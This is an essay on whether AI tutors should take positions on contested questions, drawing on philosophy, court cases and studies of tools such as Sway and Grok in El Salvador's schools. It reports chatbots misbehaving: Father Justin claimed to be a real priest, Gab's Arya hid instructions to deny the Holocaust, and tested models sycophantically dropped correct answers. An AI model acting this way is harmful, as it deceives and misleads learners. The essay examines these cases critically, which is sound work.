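Experiments on political persuasion suggest that models could do some good by taking a position. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, discusses two large studies of adults in which models persuaded people mostly through facts and evidence, and calls this good news for human rationality. If models change minds mainly by supplying relevant information, and the information is true, then a tutor told to stay neutral will leave some pupils with false beliefs that it could have corrected. However, Stafford also reports that the more persuasive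 models tended to be less accurate, and neither study examined teaching.

Suppose the tutor's answer has probability *p* of being correct, and that a learner gains a benefit *b* from believing a correct answer and suffers a harm *h* from believing a wrong one. Teaching the answer does more good than harm on average when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently when *p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*). If a wrong belief does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the tutor needs to be more than 90% likely to be right. Adding pupils multiplies the expected benefit and harm equally, so the size of a tutor's audience is not in itself a reason for silence. A large audience may still raise *h*, because pupils who all use the same tutor have fewer people around them who would notice the mistake.

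For smoking, *b* is large and *p* is close to 1, but nobody can assign *p* a value near 1 for euthanasia. The calculation also leaves out any damage to the learner's own judgement. Hand would not use it, because he asks for decisive support whatever the stakes.

Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that schools should promote confidence in proportion to the evidence. An AI tutor could do the same instead of fully endorsing a view or staying silent about it. On the minimum wage, for example, it could explain how sure it is of its estimate of job losses and which studies disagree. Some liberal philosophers would let public schools teach this way only within limits that all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

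### Who decides that a question is settled

In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, ordered that biology pupils hear a statement saying that evolution had gaps and referring them to intelligent design, the claim that life shows the work of a designer. The science teachers refused to read it out, so administrators did. Eleven parents sued, and in 2005 a federal judge ruled that the board had violated the constitutional separation of church and state. Everyone involved could have accepted the epistemic criterion, but they would still have disagreed about whether the evidence for evolution was decisive.

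The same thing happens with newer disputes. *Not up for debate* (2026), an article about refusing to debate certain questions, discusses whether trans women are women. Some people regard this as settled, while Judith Suissa and Alice Sullivan argue that what a woman is remains an open question. A developer who told a tutor to follow the evidence would still have to tell it which side had read the evidence correctly.

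With an AI tutor, the model's maker, the school and the government may each give a different answer about which questions are settled. A government may have democratic authority, but that does not make it right about biology, and China's rules for AI models show what can happen when the state decides which questions are closed. Schools know their pupils and have to face the parents, but the school board in Dover got evolution wrong. The maker may employ the most experts, but it has the widest reach and the least obligation to explain itself to a family. Teachers are professionally accountable for deciding which questions to treat as settled, as Cooling (2012) points out in *What is a controversial issue?*, but nobody has that kind of responsibility for a line in a system prompt.

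For factual questions, relying on expert consensus is a reasonable solution. Tillson would require such consensus before a teacher teaches directively, because most teachers pass on knowledge they have not tested themselves, and an AI tutor is in much the same position. Under this rule, a school could decide what the tutor covers, in what order and with which textbook's notation, but neither the school nor a government could have the tutor describe evolution as doubtful. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* similarly distinguishes respecting a classroom's conventions from confirming a mistake. Moral questions have no equivalent body of experts, as the dispute between Hand and his critics shows, so the case for letting a tutor's maker treat one as settled is much weaker.

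The remaining option is to let the model judge for itself. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, argues that educators should meet higher standards than laypeople in forming beliefs, and the standards for a model that teaches millions should presumably be at least as high. A model has read far more than any teacher and has time to consider every argument, which partly answers the worry about hurried misjudgements. But what it learned in training goes out of date, and a question can close, by Dearden's definition, after that training ends. Agreement between models is not much reassurance either, because models that take the same side on a contested issue, as they sometimes did in the *MillStone* tests, may have recognised the better argument or absorbed the same bias.

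A model can also judge correctly and then back down when a student objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* describes a test built from 360 common misconceptions in six subjects. A simulated student defends each one by misusing jargon, claiming that their notes agree, or asking the tutor not to say that they are wrong. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, backed down more often under the appeals to authority and feelings than under the jargon, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had considerable trouble with the jargon. Stronger models have since replaced both. Still, the questions had known answers, and a tutor that abandons Newton's laws because a student's notes disagree is unlikely to do better on a moral question.

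It therefore seems reasonable to rely on a model's judgement where outsiders can check it against an expert consensus, but too early to let it decide alone which moral questions are settled. Makers and developers could publish a list of the questions their tutors treat as settled, with reasons, and let teachers and subject experts challenge it. The parents in Dover could go to court because they knew what the board had ordered, but most families never see a tutor's system prompt.

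## The view that families, faiths and states may commission a tutor that teaches their outlook

The parents in Dover went to court over a one-sided lesson that a public body had chosen for their children, but many other parents choose one-sided lessons themselves. Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and evangelical schools teach children that a particular religion is true, and most democracies let them. Defenders of commissioned tutors see no reason to treat software differently. They argue that if a Catholic school may hire a catechist, it may also write a system prompt that tells an AI tutor to teach that euthanasia is wrong.

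### Liberty and a variety of tutors

Somebody has to decide what a child learns until the child can decide, and parents usually know the child best and care most about how the child fares. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives them "a prior right to choose the kind of education" their children receive. Religious freedom strengthens the parents' claim, since many religions oblige believers to pass on their faith.

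A further argument is that a variety of tutors would preserve disagreement in society. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a general state education was "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He would accept state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones. The same objection could be made to a single tutor used by every pupil, even if its developer meant it to be neutral. If Catholic, socialist, Muslim and libertarian families each used their own tutor, their children would grow up disagreeing and could learn the opposing arguments from each other. Each child would also know which way the tutor leaned, whereas pupils may not suspect bias in a tutor that everybody calls neutral. Many openly partisan tutors might therefore threaten epistemic autonomy less than one supposedly neutral tutor.

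This argument is stronger for a society than for any one child. A tutor's lean on an issue is the latent bias of its underlying model plus the slant added by the commissioner's instructions. If the slants differ and centre on zero, they cancel out in the average over many tutors, leaving only the model's bias. A single pupil still gets both the bias and the slant, while a pupil with an uninstructed tutor gets only the bias. And the bias does not cancel if all the communities build on the same two or three models. Partisan tutors help the individual pupil only if knowing about the slant lets the pupil allow for it, or if pupils of different tutors talk to each other. But some of the strict religious communities that might want their own tutor keep their children apart from everyone else's.

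### Adults who choose a partisan tutor

Adults choosing for themselves have the strongest claim to a partisan tutor. Someone preparing to become a Catholic may want a tutor that teaches Catholic doctrine as true, and a trade unionist may want to learn economics from a Marxist tutor. Both know what they have asked for, can consult other sources and can stop whenever they like. On Thomas Scanlon's account, an autonomous learner needs independent reasons for trusting a source, and an adult who knows the tutor's standpoint can at least look for them.

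One such chatbot is Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023. It answers questions from a library of Catholic documents such as encyclicals, council decrees and canon law. Longbeard presents it openly as a guide to Catholic teaching, and its answers cite the documents so users can look up the passages. The Catechism, for example, calls euthanasia morally unacceptable. A user who reads that the Church teaches this learns a fact about the Church and can still ask whether the Church is right. A user is more likely to miss that question if the tutor simply asserts that euthanasia is unacceptable.

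A tutor that is open about its standpoint can still mislead people in other ways. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholicism, released Father Justin, a chatbot with the face and dress of a priest. The organisation had chosen a priest to convey knowledge and authority. The chatbot's religion was obvious, but it told users that it was a real priest and even offered absolution. Within days Catholic Answers replaced it with a lay character called Justin.

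Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, offered a chatbot called Arya. In 2024 users got Arya to print its system prompt, which instructed it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated and that climate change is a scam. The prompt also described Arya as unbiased and instructed it not to reveal its instructions. An adult who went to Gab for right-wing politics might have expected a slant, but could not have agreed to instructions that Gab had hidden. A right to partisan teaching on contested questions also does not cover the Holocaust, because it is not a contested question.

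### Parents and faith schools

A child has not chosen the tutor, so the parents' claim needs more support. The US Supreme Court considered how far that claim reaches in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). A local court had fined three Amish and Mennonite fathers for refusing to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until 16. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It accepted that high school would expose the children to values hostile to the Amish way of life, and that the community already prepared them well for that life. In the Court's view, one or two more years of school would add little that the state needed.

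Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and mostly left out the children's. Only one of the three children had testified about her own views. Douglas wrote that an Amish child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and would need schooling for that.

In *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), born-again Christian parents in Tennessee objected to a whole reading series, including its treatment of magic, evolution and other religions, and asked the public school to excuse their children from it. A federal appeals court ruled against them. The school required the children to read and discuss the stories but not to affirm or deny any belief, and the court held that exposure alone did not violate religious freedom. The Supreme Court has since moved closer to the parents' position. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*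 (2025), it relied on *Yoder* to let parents in Maryland withdraw young children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters.

The distinction in *Mozert* is useful for AI tutors even if it now carries less legal weight. A tutor that describes the arguments for legal euthanasia exposes a pupil to them. If it then keeps arguing until the pupil says they agree, it comes much closer to requiring an affirmation. Religious parents whose public school used a tutor that did this would have a better case than Frost had.

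These cases limit what a state can do to a family, but they don't settle what a family owes its own child. Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) addresses that question. Feinberg argued that children hold some rights in trust, meaning that they cannot use them yet but adults can violate them in advance. For example, crippling a baby violates its later right to walk down the street. In the same way, an upbringing can close off careers, beliefs and ways of life before the child is old enough to choose among them. Feinberg wanted education to send children into adulthood with as many open opportunities as possible.

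A tutor that taught Catholic doctrine would not automatically violate this right, since people raised as Catholics can leave the Church. It would violate the right if it left the pupil unable to take any alternative seriously, which would also be indoctrination under the working definition. Feinberg's standard is stricter in one respect, because it also counts missing knowledge as a violation. A pupil whose tutor skipped evolution might be open-minded and still have little chance of becoming a biologist.

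Claudia Mills objects that no upbringing keeps every future open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up other things, while one who samples a little of everything never finds out what it is like to be good at any of them. Similarly, a child who visits a different place of worship every week may not learn what it is to belong to one.

Other philosophers go further and hold that children need a settled upbringing to become autonomous later. Bruce Ackerman argued that young children need a coherent culture before they can make sense of competing ones, and that the need weakens as they grow. Terence McLaughlin (1984) used a similar idea to argue that religious parents may try to give their child a faith, as long as their long-term aim is an adult who can examine that faith and keep it or give it up. Shelley Burtt added that a strict religious home can teach children to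 resist fashion and peer pressure, which autonomous people have to do.

These replies are convincing about small children. A seven-year-old in a Jewish home whose Jewish tutor tells the story of Passover as true is getting a starting point. The replies are much less convincing as a defence of a tutor that still argues one side to a fifteen-year-old. McLaughlin's defence depends on parents letting the child question the faith, so it rules out a system prompt that tells the tutor never to concede a point, whatever the pupil's age. A faith school following him could have its tutor teach from within the religion, explain fairly why other people reject it, and say so when a pupil has raised a good objection. It could also instruct the tutor to do more of this each year.

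A faith school also has less control over its tutor than its contract may suggest, because the maker limits what developers can instruct the tutor to do. Latent bias can also make the tutor depart from the school's instructions, as it may have done in the conservative history summaries. A school could check for this by asking the tutor a few hundred questions and having a theologian mark the replies.

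### States

A state has a weaker claim than a family or a faith to commission a tutor that teaches its outlook. School is compulsory, so pupils cannot stop using a state's tutor as adults can stop using Magisterium AI. A state can also give every child the same tutor, which removes the variety that Mill valued. So an argument from diversity that supports a Catholic tutor for Catholics counts against a national tutor that teaches the state's outlook. Governments have long used textbooks to teach their outlook, as China did when it rewrote its politics curriculum.

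States still have some right to teach values. Few people would want a public school to be neutral about slavery or about whether losing candidates should accept an election result. In *Kjeldsen* (1976), Danish parents challenged compulsory sex education before the European Court of Human Rights. The court let Denmark keep the lessons, but held that a state must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not aim to indoctrinate. Under that standard, a state tutor could explain the arguments about the minimum wage but could not teach the governing party's wage policy as correct.

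### Grok in El Salvador's schools

El Salvador has gone further than most countries towards giving all its pupils one company's tutor. Its education minister, Karla Trigueros, told lawmakers in November 2025 that AI would enter public classrooms in 2026 to support teachers (Galdamez, 2025, *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*). On 11 December, President Nayib Bukele's government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans to bring the chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. Bukele described El Salvador as a "testbed for innovation". xAI (2025) promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring that adjusts to each student's pace, and methods and datasets that other countries could use.

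By autumn 2026 AI tutors were in use on a smaller scale. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the wider reform began with ten schools in 2024 and has World Bank backing. It grew into a pilot in 171 public schools. In September Bukele put the total at more than 1,000 and promised to reach every public school within 18 months. Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) describes a digital platform that pupils use alongside ordinary lessons. Its tutor can set exercises, answer questions, repeat explanations and adjust the work to the pupil, for example when a pupil cannot do a sum or finds a text hard to understand.

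It is less clear how much of this is Grok. Martínez's *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026) reports that Musk wrote on X on 30 August that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", and that an executive at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the country had put it in schools for free. But El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026), an article favourable to the government, lists Grok as one of three partners in developing the tools, with Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. The pilot had also been running for just over a year when Bukele announced its results, so it seems to have started months before the agreement with xAI.

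In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the 171 schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test for individual schools, and scored close to the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. Critics questioned the comparison, and Bukele conceded much of what they said. According to *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026), he said the schools were not a representative sample, because the government had picked ones with basic infrastructure, an internet connection and a community willing to take part. He also said that the tutors alone could not account for the scores, because the schools had received teacher training and other support at the same time. The test covered reading, mathematics and science, so even without these problems the scores would not show how the tutor handles a contested question. No published study or set of transcripts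 appears to show this either.

The partners also have not said publicly who decides what the tutor teaches. In the fullest version of the announcement, Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, they promise to follow the national curriculum and set up frameworks for governance, auditing and safety, but they name nobody who will write the system prompt, approve answers or hear a parent's complaint. A curriculum settles some of what the tutor teaches, but it cannot cover every question a million pupils might ask.

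Critics worry about both partners. Newsday reports that Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in posts that xAI later removed, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* adds that it had named Donald Trump as the real winner of the 2020 election. French authorities were investigating Grok over Holocaust denial when the partners announced the programme, according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025). The same article reports that Bukele's other changes to state schools include rules on courtesy and a ban on inclusive language. Whether to use inclusive language is contested, but a tutor that follows official policy would presumably have to treat the question as settled.

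Jouli (2026), in *El Salvador*, attacks the model as education under the rules of a new financial and technological aristocracy. Others worry about privacy. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) cites complaints that the government's bitcoin wallet used people's personal data without permission, and notes that hackers broke into government institutions several times in 2024. A tutor's records could include what a pupil had asked about the president.

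The partners answer that Grok puts objectivity and truth first, and Musk said after the Hitler posts that it was improving. Officials also present light regulation as an advantage. In April 2026 Stacy Herbert, who runs El Salvador's National Bitcoin Office, called the country "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasted it with places that build "regulatory walls".

El Salvador's case shows that a government and a company can give an AI tutor to a thousand schools before telling parents who controls its answers, though it doesn't show that the government has commissioned a one-sided tutor. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 is a reason to settle who controls the answers before schools receive a tutor. Other governments have been more cautious. Singer describes a pilot in Iceland in which several hundred teachers use chatbots to plan lessons while university researchers study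 how they do it. Students do not use the chatbots for now.

### How a tutor differs from a partisan textbook

Faith schools have used one-sided textbooks for generations, and Bukele's government in El Salvador could have printed one. People who accept such textbooks may wonder why a one-sided tutor should worry them more.

A pupil who reads in a textbook that euthanasia is always wrong may think of a patient in unbearable pain. The textbook may not deal with that objection, but the pupil can take it to a friend or a teacher. An AI tutor replies to the objection at once, and to each one that follows. This could make it better than the textbook, because an honest tutor would admit that the case is hard. But a tutor instructed to win the argument could leave the pupil thinking that every doubt has an answer.

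A textbook also makes the same argument to everyone, while a tutor can work out from a conversation that one pupil cares about fairness and another about obedience to God, and argue differently with each. Good teachers adapt their explanations to each pupil in this way when they teach fractions. On a contested question, the same skill lets a tutor find whatever moves a child, such as a grandparent's recent death, whether or not it is a good reason to accept the view.

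The third difference is that parents can read a textbook. Frost found the story about telepathy by opening her daughter's reader, and every other child in the class had the same pages. A parent who tries an AI tutor for an evening sees only that evening's replies. The tutor may answer the child differently, and the developer can change its instructions overnight. Publishing the system prompt would help but would not reveal a bias that came from training. A school could let parents read the transcripts, but a fifteen-year-old who has begun to doubt the family's religion may have nobody else to ask, and would probably stop asking if a parent were reading.

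## The view that the tutor should argue sides openly as an exercise

A fourth view is that the tutor should openly argue different sides of a question to give the pupil practice in replying. For example, it tells a fifteen-year-old that it is going to argue against raising the minimum wage, does so as hard as it can, and later argues just as hard for raising it. The pupil has to find replies to both. A tutor that can answer every objection a pupil raises is worrying if its purpose is to win the pupil over, but people who hold this view think that arguing a side can strengthen the pupil's epistemic autonomy, provided the pupil knows it is an exercise and hears every side argued well.

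### Mill on hearing the other side

Mill, who feared that state schools would make everyone alike, also argued in *On Liberty* that people need to face those who disagree with them. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, set out his three reasons: the other side may be right, it may be partly right, and even if it is completely wrong, answering it teaches people why they hold their own view, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma". A pupil can benefit in this last way without changing sides.

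Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from believers "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them", not just in a teacher's summary. A language model instructed to argue against euthanasia may not believe what it argues, or anything else. But Mill also wrote that where a truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He seems to have valued belief largely because believers argue better. If so, a model can take a believer's place if its arguments are as good.

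A developer could test whether its tutor argues both sides equally well. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had students argue about issues such as abortion law, some of them for the side they opposed, while judges tried to spot who was pretending. A developer could mix its tutor's case against euthanasia with cases written by committed opponents, and ask other opponents to pick out the tutor's. If the tutor's arguments passed for one side but not the other, it would be favouring a side even if it spent equal time on both.

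People who hold a view can also draw on personal experience, which a model can't. A disabled opponent of assisted dying can describe what it is like when doctors assume that a life like theirs is not worth living. A model that spoke this way would be inventing a life, much as the chatbot Father Justin did when it told people it was a priest.

### Kelly's four stances

In *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986), the American education scholar Thomas Kelly distinguished four stances a teacher can take. Exclusive neutrality means keeping controversial questions out of the classroom, and exclusive partiality means trying to bring pupils to one answer, as a one-sided tutor does. Under neutral impartiality, the teacher runs a fair discussion without giving an opinion, like Stenhouse's neutral chair. Under committed impartiality, which Kelly considered the most defensible, the teacher states a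 view but makes sure competing views get a fair hearing.

A teacher who does this well shows pupils that someone can hold a view and take objections to it seriously, which answers part of Warnock's complaint about neutral teachers. Most teachers still prefer neutral impartiality, according to EdCan, a Canadian education network. The twelve American teachers interviewed for *Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* generally rejected Kelly's advice, partly because they couldn't be sure the classroom would be tolerant. Disclosure can also become advocacy. In Wonkhe's *The case against impartial university teaching*, a lecturer who favours disclosure admits to having "teetered" between committed impartiality and exclusive partiality in one session.

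Kelly's teacher tells pupils what she believes. A tutor that argues sides as an exercise is just as open, because it says which part it is playing, but it is not as sincere. It could come closer to Kelly's ideal by telling the pupil how its underlying model answers when nobody assigns it a side. If the model favoured legal euthanasia in 80 trials out of 100, the pupil would have a reason to look harder for arguments against it. The tutor should probably share this result at the end, because a pupil who hears it first may take it as the answer.

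### Structured academic controversy

Teachers already have a method for arguing sides as an exercise, called structured academic controversy. David and Roger Johnson, education professors at the University of Minnesota, developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. IRIS NRC's *Structured Academic Controversy* (2021), a guide for teachers, suggests using it to discuss whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) describes five steps for a group of four pupils, split into two pairs. The last column of the table shows how an AI tutor could run each step with one pupil.

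| Step | Four pupils | One pupil and an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Each pair researches its assigned side and builds the best case for it | The tutor assigns the sides at random, explains that both of them are playing a part, and gives the pupil sources for both sides |
| Present | Each pair presents its case while the other listens and takes notes | The pupil argues for $15 and the tutor argues against it, then each restates the other's case |
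| Discuss | The pairs attack each other's evidence and defend their own | The tutor presses the weakest point in the pupil's case and admits it when the pupil makes a good one |
| Swap | Each pair argues the other side, adding new facts if it can | The pupil argues against $15 and the tutor argues for it |
| Conclude | The pairs stop arguing, write a joint report, and take individual tests on both sides | The tutor drops its part, corrects anything misleading it said, and asks the pupil to write a conclusion |

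In The Discussion Project's *Structured Academic Controversy Protocol* (2023), each side has two minutes to present, and the other side has one minute to retell what it heard. *Academic Controversies Overview* (2015) has pupils swap sides and present the other pair's position "as if you were they". SERC's *How to Teach with Structured Academic Controversy* notes that assigning sides at random also protects pupils with unpopular opinions, because nobody has to reveal what they think.

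An AI tutor can't easily copy the joint conclusion. Four classmates negotiate more or less as equals, but a tutor that negotiated with a pupil would probably write most of the agreement. Letting the pupil write the conclusion alone is safer. The Johnsons also want a synthesis that everyone accepts. That is easier to reach on the minimum wage, where people can agree on a smaller or slower rise, than on euthanasia. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that some moral disagreements have no principled middle ground. A pupil could instead explain which fact or value the disagreement depends on.

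Johnson and colleagues combined the available studies of the method. Students who used it scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on achievement than students who debated, 0.68 higher than students in groups that hurried to agree, and 0.87 higher than students who worked alone. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student who used the method did better than about 66% of the debaters. These are large effects for a teaching method, but they were reported by its inventors and concern students arguing with each other. They also measure how much students learned, not how well they judge for themselves.

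A model may also be a poor opponent. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both a tutor and a student who defended a fallacious argument from a US presidential debate. In 53% of the dialogues the tutor never explicitly challenged the student, and in 60% it repeated the student's replies without adding anything. Newer models may do better. Shi and colleagues also got better results with a tutor that keeps a list of unresolved disagreements and chooses whether to ask for evidence, question an assumption or refute the argument, while a second model checks its replies.

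Tutors can use the exercise on settled questions too. Brender, Perez and colleagues (2026) built ArguBot, which always opposes the student. If the student's claim is correct, ArguBot attacks it with a common misconception. If the claim is wrong, ArguBot uses arguments from the course lectures. A biology tutor could play a critic of evolution in the same way. It would have to end by saying that the criticisms fail, because otherwise a school board like Dover's could teach intelligent design and call it an exercise.

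### How arguing a side changes the arguer

Pupils may come to believe the position they are assigned to argue. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters became more confident in their assigned position and shifted their factual beliefs to suit it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides.

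Gamba and colleagues found that such changes can last. Students who wrote in defence of the side they opposed moved 0.91 standard deviations towards it or towards the middle. Two to six weeks later the shift was still 0.73, or 80% of the original. Students who wrote in defence of their own side barely moved. Students who argued the opposite side in a text chat shifted by 0.61 at first and 0.50 later (the paper's abstract gives the first figure as 0.51), but by then they no longer differed clearly from students who had debated for their own side. The study had 203 participants, only 52 of whom were in the writing groups.

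So the exercise can change pupils' beliefs even if the tutor never tries to persuade them. Swapping sides should undo some of the change, but neither study tested this. If the side a pupil argues last has the most influence, a developer could push pupils towards one answer by always having them argue for it last. The tutor should choose both the sides and their order at random, and the developer could check whether pupils' conclusions depend on the order.

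### Robocrates and Sway

Simon Cullen, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried both an AI that argues with students and one that helps students argue with each other. He first trained a language model on feedback from students in his course on dangerous ideas, to simulate a student he could talk to. This became Robocrates, a chatbot for practising arguments about controversial topics. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU AI Tools, Including a Chatbot for Controversial Topics*, students had to argue with it for 20 minutes in autumn 2023, and some continued for 40 or 50. Their very positive feedback shows only that they liked it.

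Cullen then built Sway with Nicholas DiBella, another philosopher. Sway asks students for their opinions on a topic their instructor has chosen, then puts pairs who disagree into a text conversation. An AI facilitator called Guide asks hard questions, points out hidden assumptions and supplies facts, but takes no side. If a student writes something insulting or unhelpful, Sway suggests a better way to put it. Cullen and DiBella say in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that students take a quiz afterwards on how well they understood each other's arguments.

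Sway meets Mill's condition better than Robocrates does, since students usually hear the other side from someone who believes it. When Sway has to pair two students who agree, it picks one at random to play devil's advocate, and Guide helps that student. Some positions are unsuitable for this exercise. In the comments on Cullen and DiBella's post, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked why anyone, especially a student who belongs to the group in question, should have to work towards mutual understanding on the claim that some group of people is subhuman. Lin suggested that a human instructor might have to set the topics.

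*Sway*, a 2026 summary by Heterodox Academy, which supports the project, reports results from more than 10,000 pairs of opinions on 1,630 topics. Each pair is one student's answers before and after a conversation. Of the students who started at either end of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view, as did 51.5% on especially divisive issues such as abortion and immigration. In a survey of over 3,500 students, 87% agreed that Guide had treated both sides with equal respect and 3% disagreed.

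Students might feel equally respected even by a facilitator that regularly asked one side harder questions, so a separate study is better evidence of fairness. In that study, more than 600 politically diverse Americans noticed no lean in real Sway transcripts, but did notice one when researchers had added it. They could still have missed a small lean. In a press report quoted in Bowdoin College's *Dialogue Resources for Faculty*, Cullen accepts that other scholars would probably have designed a tool around different principles.

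Some critics also object to the data Sway collects. Downes quotes Hollis Robbins's complaint that universities are now gathering students' political beliefs "as raw material for institutional assessment". Heterodox Academy replies that instructors see only anonymised reports and cannot look up what an individual student thinks.

### Regression to the mean

The 56% figure does not show how much the conversations changed anyone's mind. Heterodox Academy mentions no control group of similar students who answered the same question twice without a conversation in between. Students who start at 7 on a 7-point scale can only stay there or move towards the middle. Their answers also vary from day to day, so someone whose usual view is 6 will sometimes answer 7 and will probably give a lower answer the next time. This tendency of people picked for an extreme score to score closer to the average the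 next time is called regression to the mean.

Suppose that 1,000 students never change their minds. The usual answer is 7 for 160 of them, 6 for another 320, and somewhere from 3 to 5 for the remaining 520. Each student gives their usual answer half the time, one point higher a quarter of the time, and one point lower a quarter of the time. Students whose usual answer is 7 can't go higher, so they answer 7 three quarters of the time.

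1. In the first survey, 120 of the students whose usual view is 7 answer 7, and so do 80 of those whose usual view is 6. That makes 200 extreme answers.
2. In the second survey, 30 of those 120 students and 60 of those 80 give a lower answer. So 90 of the 200, or 45%, seem to have become more moderate.
3. Meanwhile, 90 of the 800 students who were not at 7 the first time now answer 7, which is about 11%.

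In this example, students are four times as likely to leave the extreme as to move to it, even though nobody has changed their mind. Heterodox Academy similarly reports that Sway's students are nearly five times as likely to moderate an extreme view as to harden a moderate one. If students' answers are steadier than in the example, regression to the mean explains less of the 56%.

That explanation can't easily account for another of Sway's results. In the example, the number of students at the extreme stays at 200, but the share of Sway's students at an extreme fell by 23%. If both of Sway's figures use the same definition of extreme, then for every 100 students who started at an extreme, 56 left and about 33 others arrived. The 23% net fall is better evidence of a real effect than the 56% who left, but it is less than half as large.

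Even a net fall in the spread of opinions can happen without discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online discussion events, one on the metaverse in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. Organisers had randomly assigned people either to take part or only to answer the surveys before and after. Opinions in the survey-only group also moved closer together, with the variance typically falling by about 6% or 7%.

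Goyal and colleagues also measured how strongly people with extreme opinions moved towards the average, using a correlation that rises with the amount of movement. In 2022 it was 0.591 for people who took part in discussions and 0.582 for people who only answered the surveys, and in 2023 it was 0.564 and 0.526. Nearly all of the apparent softening therefore happened without any discussion. Discussion had a clearer effect on how people's opinions ranked relative to each other. On a typical question in 2022, about 62% of pairs of participants kept the same order from one survey to the next, compared with 65% in the control group. Sway's developers could calculate the same measure if they added a control group.

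*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two controlled experiments with 5,000 participants. People with extreme views on a gun regulation became more moderate when an AI asked them to spell out the arguments for their position than when it only corrected their grammar. The results after a month were mixed.

### A comparison of three chatbots

Sway's Guide and the Stanford chatbot don't argue a side, so studies of them can't show what happens when an AI does. *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (Ekşi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three chatbots in discussions of whether individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change. The steelman chatbot gave the best arguments against the participant's position, the Socratic one asked questions about it, and the neutral one gave balanced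 information.

Average agreement with that statement fell by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale after the steelman conversation, but rose by 1.06 after the Socratic one and 1.37 after the neutral one. Ratings of autonomy were between 4.20 and 4.35 out of 5 for all three chatbots. This might suggest that an AI can argue forcefully without making people feel it is thinking for them.

However, all 159 participants were simulated by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024 that also played the chatbots. The autonomy ratings therefore show only what a model writes when told to act like a young adult. The opinion results are also hard to interpret, because an average change does not show which side each participant started on. The steelman chatbot may have persuaded the simulated participants who agreed with the statement, or provoked resistance in those who didn't. Ekşi presents the study as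 a pilot and recommends repeating it with people, for which it provides at most a useful design.

### Whether becoming more moderate is a sign of autonomy

Even if a proper trial confirmed that Sway makes students more moderate, it would not show that they had become better at judging for themselves. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 after talking to an AI may have reconsidered the question, but may also be tired or deferring to a source that sounds authoritative. Their prototype, CONSIDER, argues against the user to clarify the user's values, and they do not count a more moderate answer as success.

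The middle of the scale is not always the most reasonable position. A pupil who moved from 7 to 4, the midpoint, on whether slavery was wrong would have learned something false. On a contested question such as the minimum wage, a pupil may start at 4 because she has never thought about it, then read the evidence and move to 6 for reasons she can explain. She has used her judgement more than a classmate who moved to 4 to end an awkward conversation. People can also be dogmatic about moderate views, for instance by assuming that the truth always lies between the two parties.

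Moving towards the middle may be a good sign if a pupil was more certain than the arguments justified. *Beyond argumentation* gives this reading some support, since the participants became more moderate by considering other perspectives, although their own arguments did not improve. But the scale alone can't distinguish this from deference. Researchers would also have to look at pupils' reasons, for example by testing whether they can explain the opposing case and whether a new argument still affects them.

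Sway's quizzes may be more useful than its opinion scores for testing whether a pupil understands the opposing case. A pupil might score 7 against euthanasia both before and after the exercise, but learn to explain the case for it well enough that a supporter would accept the explanation. Mill hoped for this kind of gain, and a quiz could detect it even though the pupil's opinion score hadn't changed.

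## How far one conversation with a persuading model moves opinions

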